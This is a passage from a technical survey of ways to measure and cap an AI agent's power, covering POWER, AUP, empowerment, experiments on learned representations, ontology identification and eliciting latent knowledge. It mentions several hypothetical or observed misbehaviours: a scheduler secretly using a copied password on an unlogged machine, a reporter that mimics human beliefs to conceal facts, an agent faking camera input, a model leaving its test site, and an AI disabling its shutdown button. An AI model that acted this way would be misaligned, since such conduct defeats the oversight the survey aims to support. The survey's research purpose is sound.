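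### Information from actions to outcomes

Empowerment dispenses with goals altogether. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, borrowing the idea of channel capacity from the theory of communication. They treat the agent's action as a message that it sends and the resulting state as the message that arrives. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that can get through:

empowerment(s) = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions at random, of I(action; resulting state)

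The symbol I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. If k actions lead with certainty to k different states, empowerment is log₂ k bits. If every action leads to the same state, it is 0. Unreliable actions give values in between. If each of two actions produces its intended outcome 90% of the time and the other action's outcome 10% of the time, empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

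In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that empowerment can't be clearly interpreted as the ability to attain goals, which they consider a key part of power. Turner also writes that POWER seems to be a better measure than empowerment.

All four measures need a set of states, a set of actions, and a model of how actions change states. An agent can sometimes estimate the values from experience without an explicit model, but the estimates still refer to its own states and actions. The other inputs differ:

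| Measure | Goals | Baseline | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | A distribution of reward functions | None | Discount factor |
| AUP | A set of auxiliary reward functions | Yes | Discount factor, size of the penalty |
| Relative reachability | None, because each state serves as a goal | Yes | Discount factor, size of the penalty |
| Empowerment | None | None | How many steps ahead to look |

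### One outcome described as three

The set of states is the input that an AI with its own ontology makes uncertain. Suppose the scheduler's model contains a single end state, "40 jobs finished by morning". The developer's accounts distinguish three ways of getting there, by spending nothing, 600 dollars or 1,200 dollars on outside machines. The laboratory is the same under both descriptions, but the measures can differ:

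| Description of the morning | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| One end state | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Three end states, and the agent chooses between them | 3/4 | 1.58 bits |
| Three end states, and chance picks one | 1/2 | 0 bits |

In the last row, each goal's expected reward is the average of three random draws. Averaged across all goals, this is still 1/2, and knowing the agent's action doesn't help predict the result. Adding detail to a description therefore raises these measures only if the agent controls the detail. For example, the scheduler's measured power doesn't increase when its model starts to track the weather outside.

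But an agent can control details that don't matter. If the scheduler can give its log file any of 1,000 names, and the model treats each name as a different end state, POWER rises to 0.999 and empowerment to almost 10 bits. By comparison, the choice between spending nothing and 1,200 dollars looks minor.

A finer description can change which action counts as seeking power. Turner and colleagues say that an action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. Suppose the scheduler must commit to one of two providers. Provider A leaves it a choice of two end states, for a POWER of 2/3, and provider B leaves it a choice of three, for a POWER of 3/4. Choosing B therefore seeks more power. If the model splits one of A's end states into three that the scheduler can choose between, A has four end states and a POWER of 4/5, so choosing A seeks more power. If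 only the end states carry rewards, the share of goals for which B is the better choice falls from 3/5 to 3/7.

Relative reachability also depends on how the world is divided into states, because it averages over them. Suppose there are four end states, all reachable at first, and an action puts one permanently out of reach. If we average over only the end states and ignore delays, the penalty is 1/4. Splitting the lost state into three raises the penalty to 3/6, while splitting one of the other states into three lowers it to 1/6.

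With POWER, the developer can prevent the rise by giving all three new end states the old one's reward. The best of three equal rewards is no better than any one of them, so POWER stays at 1/2. That would be right for file names, but for dollars the developer would want goals that reward the three states differently. Whoever writes the distribution of goals therefore decides which distinctions count, including whether spending matters. Empowerment has no goals to adjust, so the developer would have to merge the outcomes instead.

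### Does measuring ability avoid describing the world?

Turner has argued that relative reachability depends on an ontology in a way that AUP does not. Outside toy problems, an agent using relative reachability would need a way to turn its observations into states of the world and a rule for how much each state matters. AUP needs only goals that the agent can score, and a developer can define these on the agent's observations, such as instrument readings. Turner also expects the choice of goals to matter little for large gains in power, since an agent that took over every machine in the laboratory would be better able to achieve almost any goal.

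His blog post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019) supports this with everyday examples. Losing one's keys or being locked in a room changes very little about the world, but a lot about what a person can do. Turner concludes that people judge how much an event matters by its effect on their ability to get what they want, and that a physical change in the world is necessary but not sufficient for an event to matter.

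Turner concedes in the same post that some ontology is still necessary. He accepts any ontology that can represent what the agent cares about, and rules out only ridiculous ones, such as treating everything as a single state. The splitting example shows why, since POWER in a one-state model is 1/2 whatever the agent does. The scheduler's model is far more detailed, but it doesn't represent dollars either.

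A reader of the post raised a deeper objection: an agent's goals are functions of variables in its model, and those variables may not correspond to anything real. For example, some people believe in ghosts and want them to be happy. If an AI tries to preserve these people's ability to make ghosts happy as they see it, it can succeed by deceiving them. If it tries to preserve their actual ability, it is unclear what it should preserve. Turner agreed that the formal definitions were not good enough to use as an explicit objective, but replied that AUP tries to avoid the problem by penalising the AI for actions that would take power away from people, without requiring it to work out what they want.

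Defining goals on observations removes the ghosts, but an agent's inputs are part of its ontology too, as de Blanc noted. Suppose the laboratory connects the scheduler to 1,000 temperature sensors that respond to how it distributes jobs. The scheduler could then achieve many new goals about sensor readings, so its power score would rise a lot, although it controls no more machines than before. Conversely, an agent that could write anything into its own inputs could already achieve every goal defined on them, so acquiring more machines would barely change its score.

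Critics have also objected that a measure that doesn't include human values can't distinguish important effects from trivial ones. Their example is a robot that can save time by kicking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Usually nobody would mind, but the bucket might contain a carefully prepared salt solution, or water that somebody treasures. Without information about people's preferences, the measure must give the same penalty whether or not anyone values what's in the bucket. Turner answers that AUP is meant to stop an agent from taking away people's ability to get what they want, not to make this distinction.

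That answer seems more convincing for a limit on power than for a limit on side effects, because a developer who wants to stop the scheduler from taking over the laboratory doesn't need to know about the bucket. However, a version of the problem does affect power in the case of the file names, where the developer needs to discount control over trivial details and so has to decide which details are trivial. Another reader of Turner's post drew the stronger conclusion that the AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and the human ontology. A third replied that mistakes in the auxiliary goals should be less dangerous than mistakes in a goal that the agent maximises. This is plausible, since the auxiliary goals only restrain the agent, and it is consistent with Turner's results with random goals.

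### Measuring human power instead

Heitzig and Potham approach the problem from the other side. Instead of penalising an AI for its own power, they would have it protect and increase the power of the people around it. They set out the idea in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), and their 2026 paper derives a revised version from a list of desirable properties. For example, adding a goal that a person has no chance of attaining shouldn't change that person's power. The measure for one person is:

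power in bits = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals, of Cᶻ

A goal is a set of states that the person might want to bring about, and C is the probability that the person will attain it, reduced for delay. The exponent z must exceed 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, the same as under empowerment. The exponent gives more weight to goals that the person can attain reliably. With z = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, but someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits.

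C depends on how people behave, so the measure allows for human mistakes. An AI maximising empowerment would offer a person as many options as possible. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, by contrast, the best number of options is about (eᵇ − 1)/(z − 1), where b describes how reliably the person picks the best option. With b and z both equal to 2, the AI would offer about six.

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power using a formula that gives more weight to those with less. At a moderate setting, taking away one person's last choice between two options lowers the result by more than the AI could raise it by giving any amount of power to another person who also started with two options.

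In the splitting example, if each outcome is a goal, this measure of power rises from 0 to 1.58 bits when one outcome is split into three that the person can choose between. If chance picks among the three instead, it falls to −1.58 bits, whereas POWER and empowerment stay the same. A model that adds details nobody controls would therefore make people look less powerful, unless the goals ignore those details.

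Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper rejects treating each final state as a goal, partly because such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". The 2026 paper warns that a list of goals could distort the results if it divides some goals into many more variations than others. An appendix suggests making every state a possible goal, which avoids the need for a separate list. But the measure then depends directly on how the world model divides up states, which is close to the problem identified in the 2025 paper.

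Both papers assume the AI already has a suitable world model, and the later one explicitly leaves training it out of scope. In the 2025 experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with a person stuck behind a locked door. The researchers supplied the grid and counted every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing which cell the person wanted to reach.

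The robot's incentive to open the door depends on those cells. Suppose the person can reach four cells before the door opens and 16 afterwards. Ignoring delays and mistakes, the person's power rises from 2 bits to 4. If the robot's model represented everything beyond the door as one place, power would rise only to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and the robot would have much less reason to fetch the key.

Increasing human power doesn't necessarily limit the AI's. Heitzig and Potham point out that an AI doing research for people might gain more power than those people do, because only the AI understands some of the findings. They also expect that the AI would let people pause it in most cases but would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. The 2026 paper suggests that developers could also use the measure as a constraint, permitting an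 action only if it isn't expected to reduce people's long-term power. A developer who wanted to cap what the AI itself acquires would still need a separate limit.

### From a power score to a named resource

All these measures assign a number to a whole state, but a budget has to apply to something in particular. The natural way to measure what one thing contributes is to compare two states that differ only in that thing. If the scheduler's POWER is 0.80 with 1,200 dollars in its account and 0.75 with an empty account, and nothing else differs, the money contributes 0.05.

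This comparison requires a model in which dollars can change while everything else stays fixed. The scheduler's model has only queue credit, and raising the credit from 40 to 41 wouldn't show which of its sources provided the extra ability.

Even with separate variables, the contribution of one resource can depend on the others. Suppose the scheduler needs both an account with the provider and a payment card to buy anything, and can't obtain either without help. With both, it can choose among four end states; otherwise it has only one. POWER is then 1/2 with neither item or only one, and 4/5 with both. Whichever item is added second appears to contribute 0.3, and the other nothing. The developer could average over the two orders and credit each item with 0.15, but that is a convention for dividing the total.

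Giving an agent secret information, such as a 256-bit key, adds nothing to its POWER. POWER assumes a perfect planner in a fully observed world, and one of the plans available to that planner is to type the correct key, even if nobody has told it the key. Relative reachability and AUP have the same problem because they also take the best of all possible plans. To give the key any value, the developer needs a model that represents what the agent doesn't know. Heitzig and Potham include a version of their measure for people who see only part of the state, which could in principle handle such cases.

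Heitzig and Potham assume that this problem is already solved when they discuss resources. In their example, an AI divides a fixed amount of a resource between two people, and a function f converts each person's share into bits of power. They conclude that the AI will prefer an equal split unless f curves upwards steeply enough. The result is useful if f is known, but finding f for an unfamiliar resource would require the same one-at-a-time comparison.

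### Options that the model leaves out

These formulas count only the options in the model they use. Suppose the scheduler's model contains three reachable end states but omits the provider's 5,000 dollars of credit, which would make three more reachable. A developer who calculates POWER from that model gets 3/4, although the true figure is 6/7, or about 0.86. If the scheduler later learns about the credit, its score will jump even though nothing in the laboratory has changed.

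AUP wouldn't penalize the discovery, because it compares taking an action with doing nothing, and once the model includes the credit, the scheduler could ask for it later in either case. The penalty for asking would also be small if the offer stays open, because asking now instead of tomorrow makes little difference to what the scheduler can achieve.

The opposite error is also possible. Heitzig and Potham warn that mistakes in training the world model, deciding how finely it divides the world, or choosing the goals could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models. An AI using such a model might credit people with choices they don't have. A similar bias could affect an AI's measure of its own power. If the same training process shapes the model and penalises high power scores, a model that omits some of the agent's options would receive a lower penalty, although the agent might also plan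 less well.

The developer could calculate the score from a separate model instead of the agent's. Retraining the agent would then not change the score's definition, and the separate model could include dollars as a variable from the start. But like a list of resources, that model would contain only what its builders had thought of.

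## Experiments that measure power in a learned representation

A neural network can learn a description of an agent's surroundings from recordings, so a developer doesn't have to write a separate model by hand. Researchers have calculated both AUP and empowerment from learned descriptions. The two main experiments are a 2020 study of a computer game and a 2026 study of language-model agents.

### A game with things to break

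The first tests of AUP used grid worlds with a few dozen states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is alive or dead (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019, *SafeLife 1.0*). At each step, a dead square with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living square with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies. A small disturbance can therefore spread in ways that are hard to predict.

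The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy life in neighbouring squares. Depending on the task, it earns points for building patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which are often fragile. Wainwright and Eckersley left them out of the reward to test whether an agent avoids damage that nobody told it to avoid.

The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of a game with those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing. It measures how far the cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other, plus a fixed penalty for each missing or extra cell. Zero is a perfect score, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4. The agent never receives this score during training.

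### One number as the auxiliary goal

AUP's penalty depends on a set of auxiliary goals. In the small grid worlds, Turner could generate these goals by giving every state a random reward, but in SafeLife an agent would need far too much experience to learn to pursue such a goal.

Turner and colleagues used an autoencoder instead, which is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the input from the compressed version. Theirs compressed a picture of the game into a single number, and making that number high became the only auxiliary goal. In the standard version, training took five million steps:

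1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acts at random, and the autoencoder then learns from the resulting pictures.
2. For the next million steps, a second network learns how much of the number the agent could collect in future after each possible action.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent learns its task, and the second network's estimates determine the AUP penalty for each action. The weight of the penalty, λ, rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

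Like queue credit, this number has no name or agreed meaning. AUP can still use it as long as damaging actions change how high the agent could push it.

The table compares the AUP agent with a plain agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the plain agent's | Reward, compared with the plain agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Append-still-easy: build patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
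| Append-still: build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Append-spawn: build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Prune-still-easy: remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A much simpler penalty, applied for every square that differs from its starting value, led to fewer side effects than AUP in append-still and prune-still-easy. Those tasks have no random cells, so the agent causes most of the changes. But the agent earned less reward with the simple penalty than with AUP, and in append-spawn it usually earned none. AUP's advantage is clearest when the world also changes by itself.

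### What the compression contributed

To see whether the autoencoder mattered, Turner and colleagues also tried a random projection, which shrinks the picture and adds up its pixels with random weights. This version did much worse than the autoencoder in append-still-easy, slightly worse in append-still, and no better than the plain agent in prune-still-easy. In append-spawn, it matched the autoencoder's reward and removed 48% of the plain agent's side effects, compared with 61% for the autoencoder. One sentence in the paper describes the random projection's results in append-spawn as extremely poor, which conflicts with these figures and with the paper's discussion. The learned compression helped, but in append-spawn the agent got most of the benefit without it.

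Turner and colleagues tried autoencoders that produced 4, 16 or 64 numbers, and defined each auxiliary goal as a random weighted sum of them. In most settings, using more numbers led to more side effects. The agent found these goals harder to learn, so the penalty probably relied on poor estimates of what the agent could achieve. An exception was training on a new level in every game. There, 16 numbers showed promise in reducing side effects without reducing reward, perhaps because a single number is too little to describe so many levels.

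Using four or eight auxiliary goals also worked worse than using one. This was the reverse of the result in the small grid worlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain it. They suspect that one goal was enough because destroying a pattern lowers the agent's prospects for many goals at once. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

This experiment measured side effects by counting disturbed green cells, and the paper reports no measure of the resources the agent acquired. AUP might also restrain acquisition in a game that offers tools or territory, but these results can't confirm that. Turner and colleagues tested most agents on the same levels the agents had trained on, and found that AUP's performance varied with which levels were generated.

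### Empowerment from written records

Agents built on language models mostly deal in text, such as web pages and replies from software tools. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, present a way to estimate empowerment, the information that actions carry into future states, from written records of what such agents saw and did. The method works as follows:

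1. From each recorded run, take an observation, the action the agent chose, and a later observation from the same run. The gap between the two observations is random, with short gaps more likely.
2. Use a text encoder, a network that has already learned from other text, to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers. A small extra network shortens the list to 32.
3. Train two scoring functions to pick the true later observation out of a batch that also contains observations from other runs. The first function sees only the starting observation, while the second also sees the action.
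4. Treat each score as an estimate of a logarithm: how much more likely the later observation is, given what the function saw, than it is in general.
5. Subtract the first score from the second, and average the result over all the samples.

The "in general" part cancels in the subtraction, which leaves:

effective empowerment = the average of log₂ [P(later observation | start, action) / P(later observation | start)]

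For example, suppose an agent chooses each of two links half the time, and each link always opens its own page. Knowing which link it chose raises the next page's probability from 1/2 to 1, so effective empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

Effective empowerment differs from the standard definition of empowerment, which takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions. An agent that always clicks the first link has an effective empowerment of 0, even if the second link would have worked. If a resource limit used this measure, an agent that holds a password but never varies its behaviour would appear to have no power.

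Song and colleagues checked the method in Gridworld, a grid with boxes to push, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Both are text games small enough to count outcomes directly. The estimates ranked states in nearly the same order as the counts, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.94.

They then had a language model reword each state's description, so that "the agent is at (2, 3)" might become "the agent sits comfortably at location (2, 3)". Counting treats every new wording as a new state. A sentence that occurs only once in the records has only one action and one result, so counting detects no choice there. The table gives the typical error per state, in bits.

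| Method | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with varied wording | 0.302 | 0.438 |
| Learned estimator, with varied wording | 0.048 | 0.127 |
| Learned estimator, with fixed wording | 0.056 | 0.158 |

In Gridworld, the encoder removed a false distinction, whereas in the scheduler's case the model merged outcomes that the developer wanted to keep apart.

The Tower of Hanoi result is less secure. According to an appendix, the true average was 0.295 bits, but the learned estimator averaged only 0.025 with varied wording, further off than the 0.082 from counting. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table, since an average 0.27 bits too low would normally mean typical errors at least that large. Song and colleagues attribute the drop partly to rewording that loses information. One of their examples lists the four disks as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

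### What a password was worth

In the part of the study closest to resource limits, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a simulated shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Without that memory it failed in all 20 runs, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182.

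For the successful version of GPT-4o, typing a valid username or password had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for an invalid one. Most of the statistical support for this difference comes from passwords, which averaged 0.154 bits when valid and −0.112 bits when invalid. The gap for usernames was similar, at 0.204 bits, but not statistically significant, perhaps because the records contained only 22 invalid usernames.

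Unlike POWER, relative reachability and AUP, this estimator gives a correct password some value, because it uses the behaviour of agents that didn't know the password in advance. It does this without anyone specifying that passwords are important. Song and colleagues therefore suggest using it to flag actions that greatly increase an agent's control.

A developer should be careful about setting a limit in these units. True empowerment can't be negative, so the estimate of −0.094 bits must contain an error. The two scores also contain leftover terms that cancel only approximately, and one of those terms can depend on the action. Part of the difference between valid and invalid entries could therefore come from the estimator.

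The login was also necessary for the assigned task, and the prompt Song and colleagues print for these websites names the page with the passwords. The study shows that the estimate can rise when an agent gains access, but it doesn't test whether the estimate differs between access the developer intended and access the developer would have refused.

### Error messages and outside websites

The same estimator gave misleading results in a customer-service test, in which agents handle requests by calling software tools. Song and colleagues compared three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model. On airline requests, empowerment and performance both rose with model size, with empowerment going from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. On retail requests, where the models succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, empowerment fell as size increased. The smaller models invented many kinds of invalid tool call and received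 a different error message for each. The estimator counted this as influence because the action determined which message came back.

Being able to produce different error messages counted as influence under the definition of empowerment, as did the scheduler's choice among 1,000 possible log-file names. The learned encoder had merged different wordings of the same state, but it did not merge different error messages, because their text differed.

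A second failure occurred on a copy of Reddit. In 43 of 106 runs, the largest of the three Qwen models left the copy for outside web pages, most often the real Reddit. The model performed poorly on the tasks, but its empowerment estimate was about as high as those of GPT-4o-mini and o3. Song and colleagues call the estimate artificially inflated.

That criticism is fair if the aim is to measure skill, but a developer who wants to limit an agent's reach might want the score to rise when the agent leaves the test site. But the score wouldn't be a reliable warning, because about a fifth of the outside visits were to blank pages, and the error messages show that an agent can also score high while achieving nothing.

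On a simulated shopping site, better-performing agents didn't have higher empowerment. Song and colleagues suggest that the hard part there was reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right pages. They also warn that empowerment misses indirect influence on others' beliefs and decisions. Such influence would include the scheduler persuading an operator to move its jobs up the queue.

### Empowerment inside planning models

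In the login study, the text encoder was separate from the agent. Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, instead calculate empowerment inside learned world models that a planner uses to choose actions. These models learn from images of simulated tasks such as pushing a block or moving a jointed arm. The formula is:

empowerment = ½ log det(I + E⁻¹S)

S describes how much the predicted future varies when the actions vary, E describes the size of the model's prediction errors, and I is the identity matrix. If the internal state is a single number, the formula reduces to ½ log(1 + S/E). With S equal to 3 and E equal to 1, empowerment is 1 bit. If further training reduces E to 0.2, empowerment rises to 2 bits, although the agent's control over the world has not changed. The measure therefore depends on both what the agent can affect and how well the model predicts it.

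Any linear, reversible rescaling or mixing of the model's internal numbers changes S and E in matching ways, so the formula's result stays the same. This helps a developer who can't interpret the internal state. It wouldn't help recover the dollars missing from the scheduler's model, because merging two outcomes is not reversible.

Wu and colleagues used empowerment to predict which versions of a model would plan successfully. Within each of three tasks, empowerment and success had a rank correlation of between 0.71 and 0.86, and on a held-out maze task the correlation was 0.87. It fell to 0.40 when they pooled the three tasks, and was 0.12 across four other ways of training a world model. They conclude that a given amount of empowerment doesn't indicate the same planning quality in different tasks. This gives a reason to doubt that a developer could set an empowerment limit in bits for one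 task and reuse it for another, although planning success isn't the same as power.

A combined score did better, reaching a correlation of 0.88 across the same three tasks. It counts empowerment only up to a fixed level, and it also uses the precision each task requires and recordings of expert actions. A person has to supply the level, the precision and the recordings.

Estimates of empowerment can also depend on the estimation method. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) compares two methods on a swinging pendulum and a ball in a box. Empowerment should be highest when the pendulum points straight up or the ball is in the centre of the box. One method found both states, while the other missed them. The comparison used only one training run for each, so it can't show how often this happens.

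*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates the maximum form of empowerment from existing recordings. The method trains K behaviours and measures how easily one could tell from a later internal state which behaviour led there. Identifying one of K equally likely behaviours provides at most log₂ K bits of information, so with 16 behaviours the estimate can't exceed 4 bits, however much the agent controls.

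### World models written by language models

A developer could ask a language model to write a world model from a description of the situation, instead of training one on recordings. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, tested this with five language models and nine simple games for which they had written reference versions. Each language model wrote a world model of each game three times, for a total of 135. Automatic checks accepted 134 as consistent and able to run, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference.

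The language models added structure more often than not. In one bidding game, Claude Opus 5 invented bids that the instructions ruled out and produced 101 states. Djaffal and colleagues point out that some mismatches may be reasonable alternatives, because their comparison also penalises valid choices to describe a game in more or less detail. Even a reasonable alternative could change the measured power. In a separate test about a robot arranging seats at a dinner, one language model wrote five end states and another wrote two. If the robot could choose freely among them, its POWER would be 5/6 under the first description and 2/3 under the second.

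Djaffal and colleagues make the same argument about reachability and empowerment, but they didn't calculate either measure, so the size of the effect in their examples is unknown. Repeating identical instructions can also produce different structures. Only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference all three times.

### Who chose the representation

In both main experiments, the researchers chose the representation. The SafeLife autoencoder learned from shrunken pictures of the screen, while the network that played the game used the game's internal data. The autoencoder therefore gave the agent an auxiliary goal that it could learn to pursue but that came from outside its own view of the game. Turner and colleagues chose the autoencoder's training pictures, collected them from random play, and set its output to a single number.

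In the language-agent study, Song and colleagues used a text encoder to treat different wordings as the same state, and their choice of encoder affected the results. In Gridworld with varied wording, the error ranged from 0.034 to 0.054 bits across three encoders, and the smallest encoder was the most accurate. Leaving an encoder unchanged instead of adjusting it slightly to the task roughly doubled the error. The method didn't use the internal activity of GPT-4o or the other agents, so it couldn't show how they represented a password or whether they distinguished one error message from another.

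Wu and colleagues came closest to using an agent's own representation, because their planner searches in the same internal space where they measured empowerment. They still chose the training method, the variations in the actions and how far ahead to look. They used the measure to judge the model's quality, not to limit the agent.

A developer could likewise train a separate encoder for the scheduler on the laboratory's records and keep it fixed while retraining the agent. But the encoder would learn only from those records. If they contained job lists and machine loads but no invoices, the encoder could represent a run that spent 1,200 dollars the same way as one that spent nothing.

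## Finding the resource concept inside a trained model

A developer could look for the capped quantity in the scheduler's own world model instead of training a separate encoder. This is a case of ontology identification, which means finding the part of a model's ontology that corresponds to a given thing in the world or a human concept. The best-known example uses diamond, which is much easier to define than a resource.

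### Diamonds and carbon atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Even with this clear definition, the programmer may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, or may know exactly what they are made of but not how the agent's model represents them.

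Suppose the agent considers every computer program, up to some limit on length and running time, that could predict the pictures from its webcam. The programmer can interpret the outputs of these programs, because they are predicted pictures. One program may also contain a model of every atom in the room, but the programmer has no general rule for finding the atoms in it. If the programmer set a goal in terms of the pictures instead, such as seeing diamonds, the agent could succeed by putting pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam.

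The programmer could avoid the search by fixing the representation in advance. In Arbital's second version, every hypothesis the agent considers describes a universe of classical atoms. Each carbon atom is represented as a type-6 object with a list of the atoms bonded to it. To measure the amount of diamond, the agent counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

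This would work if the universe consisted of classical atoms. In the real universe, the agent will see evidence of nuclear and quantum physics, which it can explain only in terms of classical atoms. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the webcam shows. The agent will then try to make diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer. The programmer's definition still applies as written, but it no longer counts anything the programmer would call diamond.

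A reader commenting on the page objected that the difficulty comes from using diamond as the example. Diamond is so easy to define that programmers are tempted to write the definition directly into a model, which everyone agrees won't work for more complicated goals. An agent could instead learn what a word refers to from its observations, and its understanding of the word would then change with its beliefs about physics. This is a good reason to prefer labelled examples to hand-written definitions, but the problem remains because the developer still has to check that the agent learned the intended thing from the examples.

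### Searching for processor-hours

A developer who wants to find "processor-hours held" in the scheduler's model faces both of Arbital's problems. The laboratory may not have decided whether an hour on a virtual machine that shares its chip with three others counts as a full processor-hour. Even if the laboratory has decided, the model may represent only queue credit.

Arbital suggests restricting the agent to models written in a language that people can search, and then searching by description. For diamond, the programmer would look for objects bonded to four objects of the same kind. For processor-hours, engineers could look for a quantity that rises by ten when the scheduler reserves ten hours and falls by two when it runs a job, since each job takes two hours. Twice the queue credit also fits this description exactly, because queue credit rises by five and falls by one in the same cases.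 But queue credit also rises when the operators move a job up the queue, which adds no hours. The engineers therefore have to think of changes that should not affect the quantity and include them in the description.

Arbital also suggests identifying diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. The laboratory could similarly look for whatever in the model causes entries in the accounting log. This may find the hours on machines that the log covers, but it would miss hours on other machines because they cause no entries.

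### Why "resource" is harder than "diamond"

"Resource" describes a role, as Zimmermann argued about minerals. A processor-hour, a password and an operator's goodwill can all play that role, but they don't share a structure that engineers could search for, as diamonds do. A carbon atom bonded to four others is part of a diamond regardless of who owns it or what they want.

Engineers would therefore need to compare the model's predictions when the agent has a candidate resource with its predictions when the agent doesn't. They can do this only for candidates they have already thought of and that the model represents separately.

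"Resource" also has more borderline cases than "diamond". Arbital's example for diamond is carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts depends on the purpose of the goal, so physical facts alone can't settle it. For the scheduler, someone must similarly decide whether a place in the queue, unclaimed credit and a helper program's hours count as resources.

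An agent that plans well has to favour situations in which it has what it needs. Its evaluations of those situations may therefore show how much it values a thing, even if its world model has no category for resources. Experiments on chess programs have used this approach to recover the values of the pieces.

### Training a model to answer questions

A developer could also train the model to answer questions about what it predicts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses this approach in theory. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people judge each of the AI's plans by watching the camera recording it predicts. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. The AI's internal state might represent the theft, since the AI had to work out what would happen to predict the recording.

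For the scheduler, the accounting log can take the place of the camera. The method would work as follows:

1. The predictor, which is the scheduler's world model, takes the records so far and a proposed plan. It works out what will happen and predicts tomorrow's log.
2. The developer adds a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language.
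3. People answer questions about cases simple enough for them to be sure, and training adjusts the reporter to match their answers.
4. The developer then uses the reporter on plans that people can't follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result from step 3. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator can find the diamond and report whether it is in the vault. A human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted records, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

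The table uses both to answer the question "Did the agent gain computing capacity?" In the last case, the scheduler uses a copied password to run jobs on a colleague's machine, which the log doesn't cover.

| What the agent does | What the log shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves ten processors | Ten processors reserved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
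| Waits | Nothing | No | No | No |
| Uses a colleague's machine | Nothing | No | Yes | No |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two, both reporters match every answer, so the data favour neither. Including the last case makes things worse because the person's answer is wrong and the human simulator reproduces it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training answers contain this mistake. The human simulator matches all 1,000 answers, while the direct translator matches only 980. Collecting more answers from the same people, with the same log, would only add evidence for the human simulator.

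The laboratory could improve the answers by asking a trusted engineer to gain capacity secretly and label the case correctly. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar strategy. It would penalise a reporter that gives the answers an ordinary observer would give, but not one that reasons from the log and the plan as well as any person could. That reporter would detect every trick the engineer could devise but miss any that depended on facts no human understood. Such a reporter might be good enough for a laboratory scheduler, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that also works for AI systems far more capable than people.

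### Preferring the simpler reporter

One proposed remedy is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a person's whole way of reasoning about the situation, while a direct translator needs only to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor. If both match the training answers equally well, the penalty should favour the translator.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. Suppose a human simulator for the laboratory takes 1,000 units to specify, and a direct translator takes one unit for each internal variable it reads. If information about computing capacity is spread over 50 variables, the translator is much simpler. If a larger predictor spreads the same information over 5,000 variables, the human simulator is simpler, because people's reasoning hasn't changed and the simulator still takes 1,000 units to specify.

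Limiting the reporter to one question makes the translator simpler, but Christiano and colleagues point out that the translator can still be more complex than the human simulator if the predictor is large enough. The translator also has more to cover when the question is about "resources held", which includes everything that could serve as a resource, than when it is about "processor-hours held", which is one kind of thing. A complexity penalty is therefore more likely to favour the human simulator when the question is about resources in general.

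They are more hopeful about penalising computation time, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But they couldn't show that this advantage would always be large enough.

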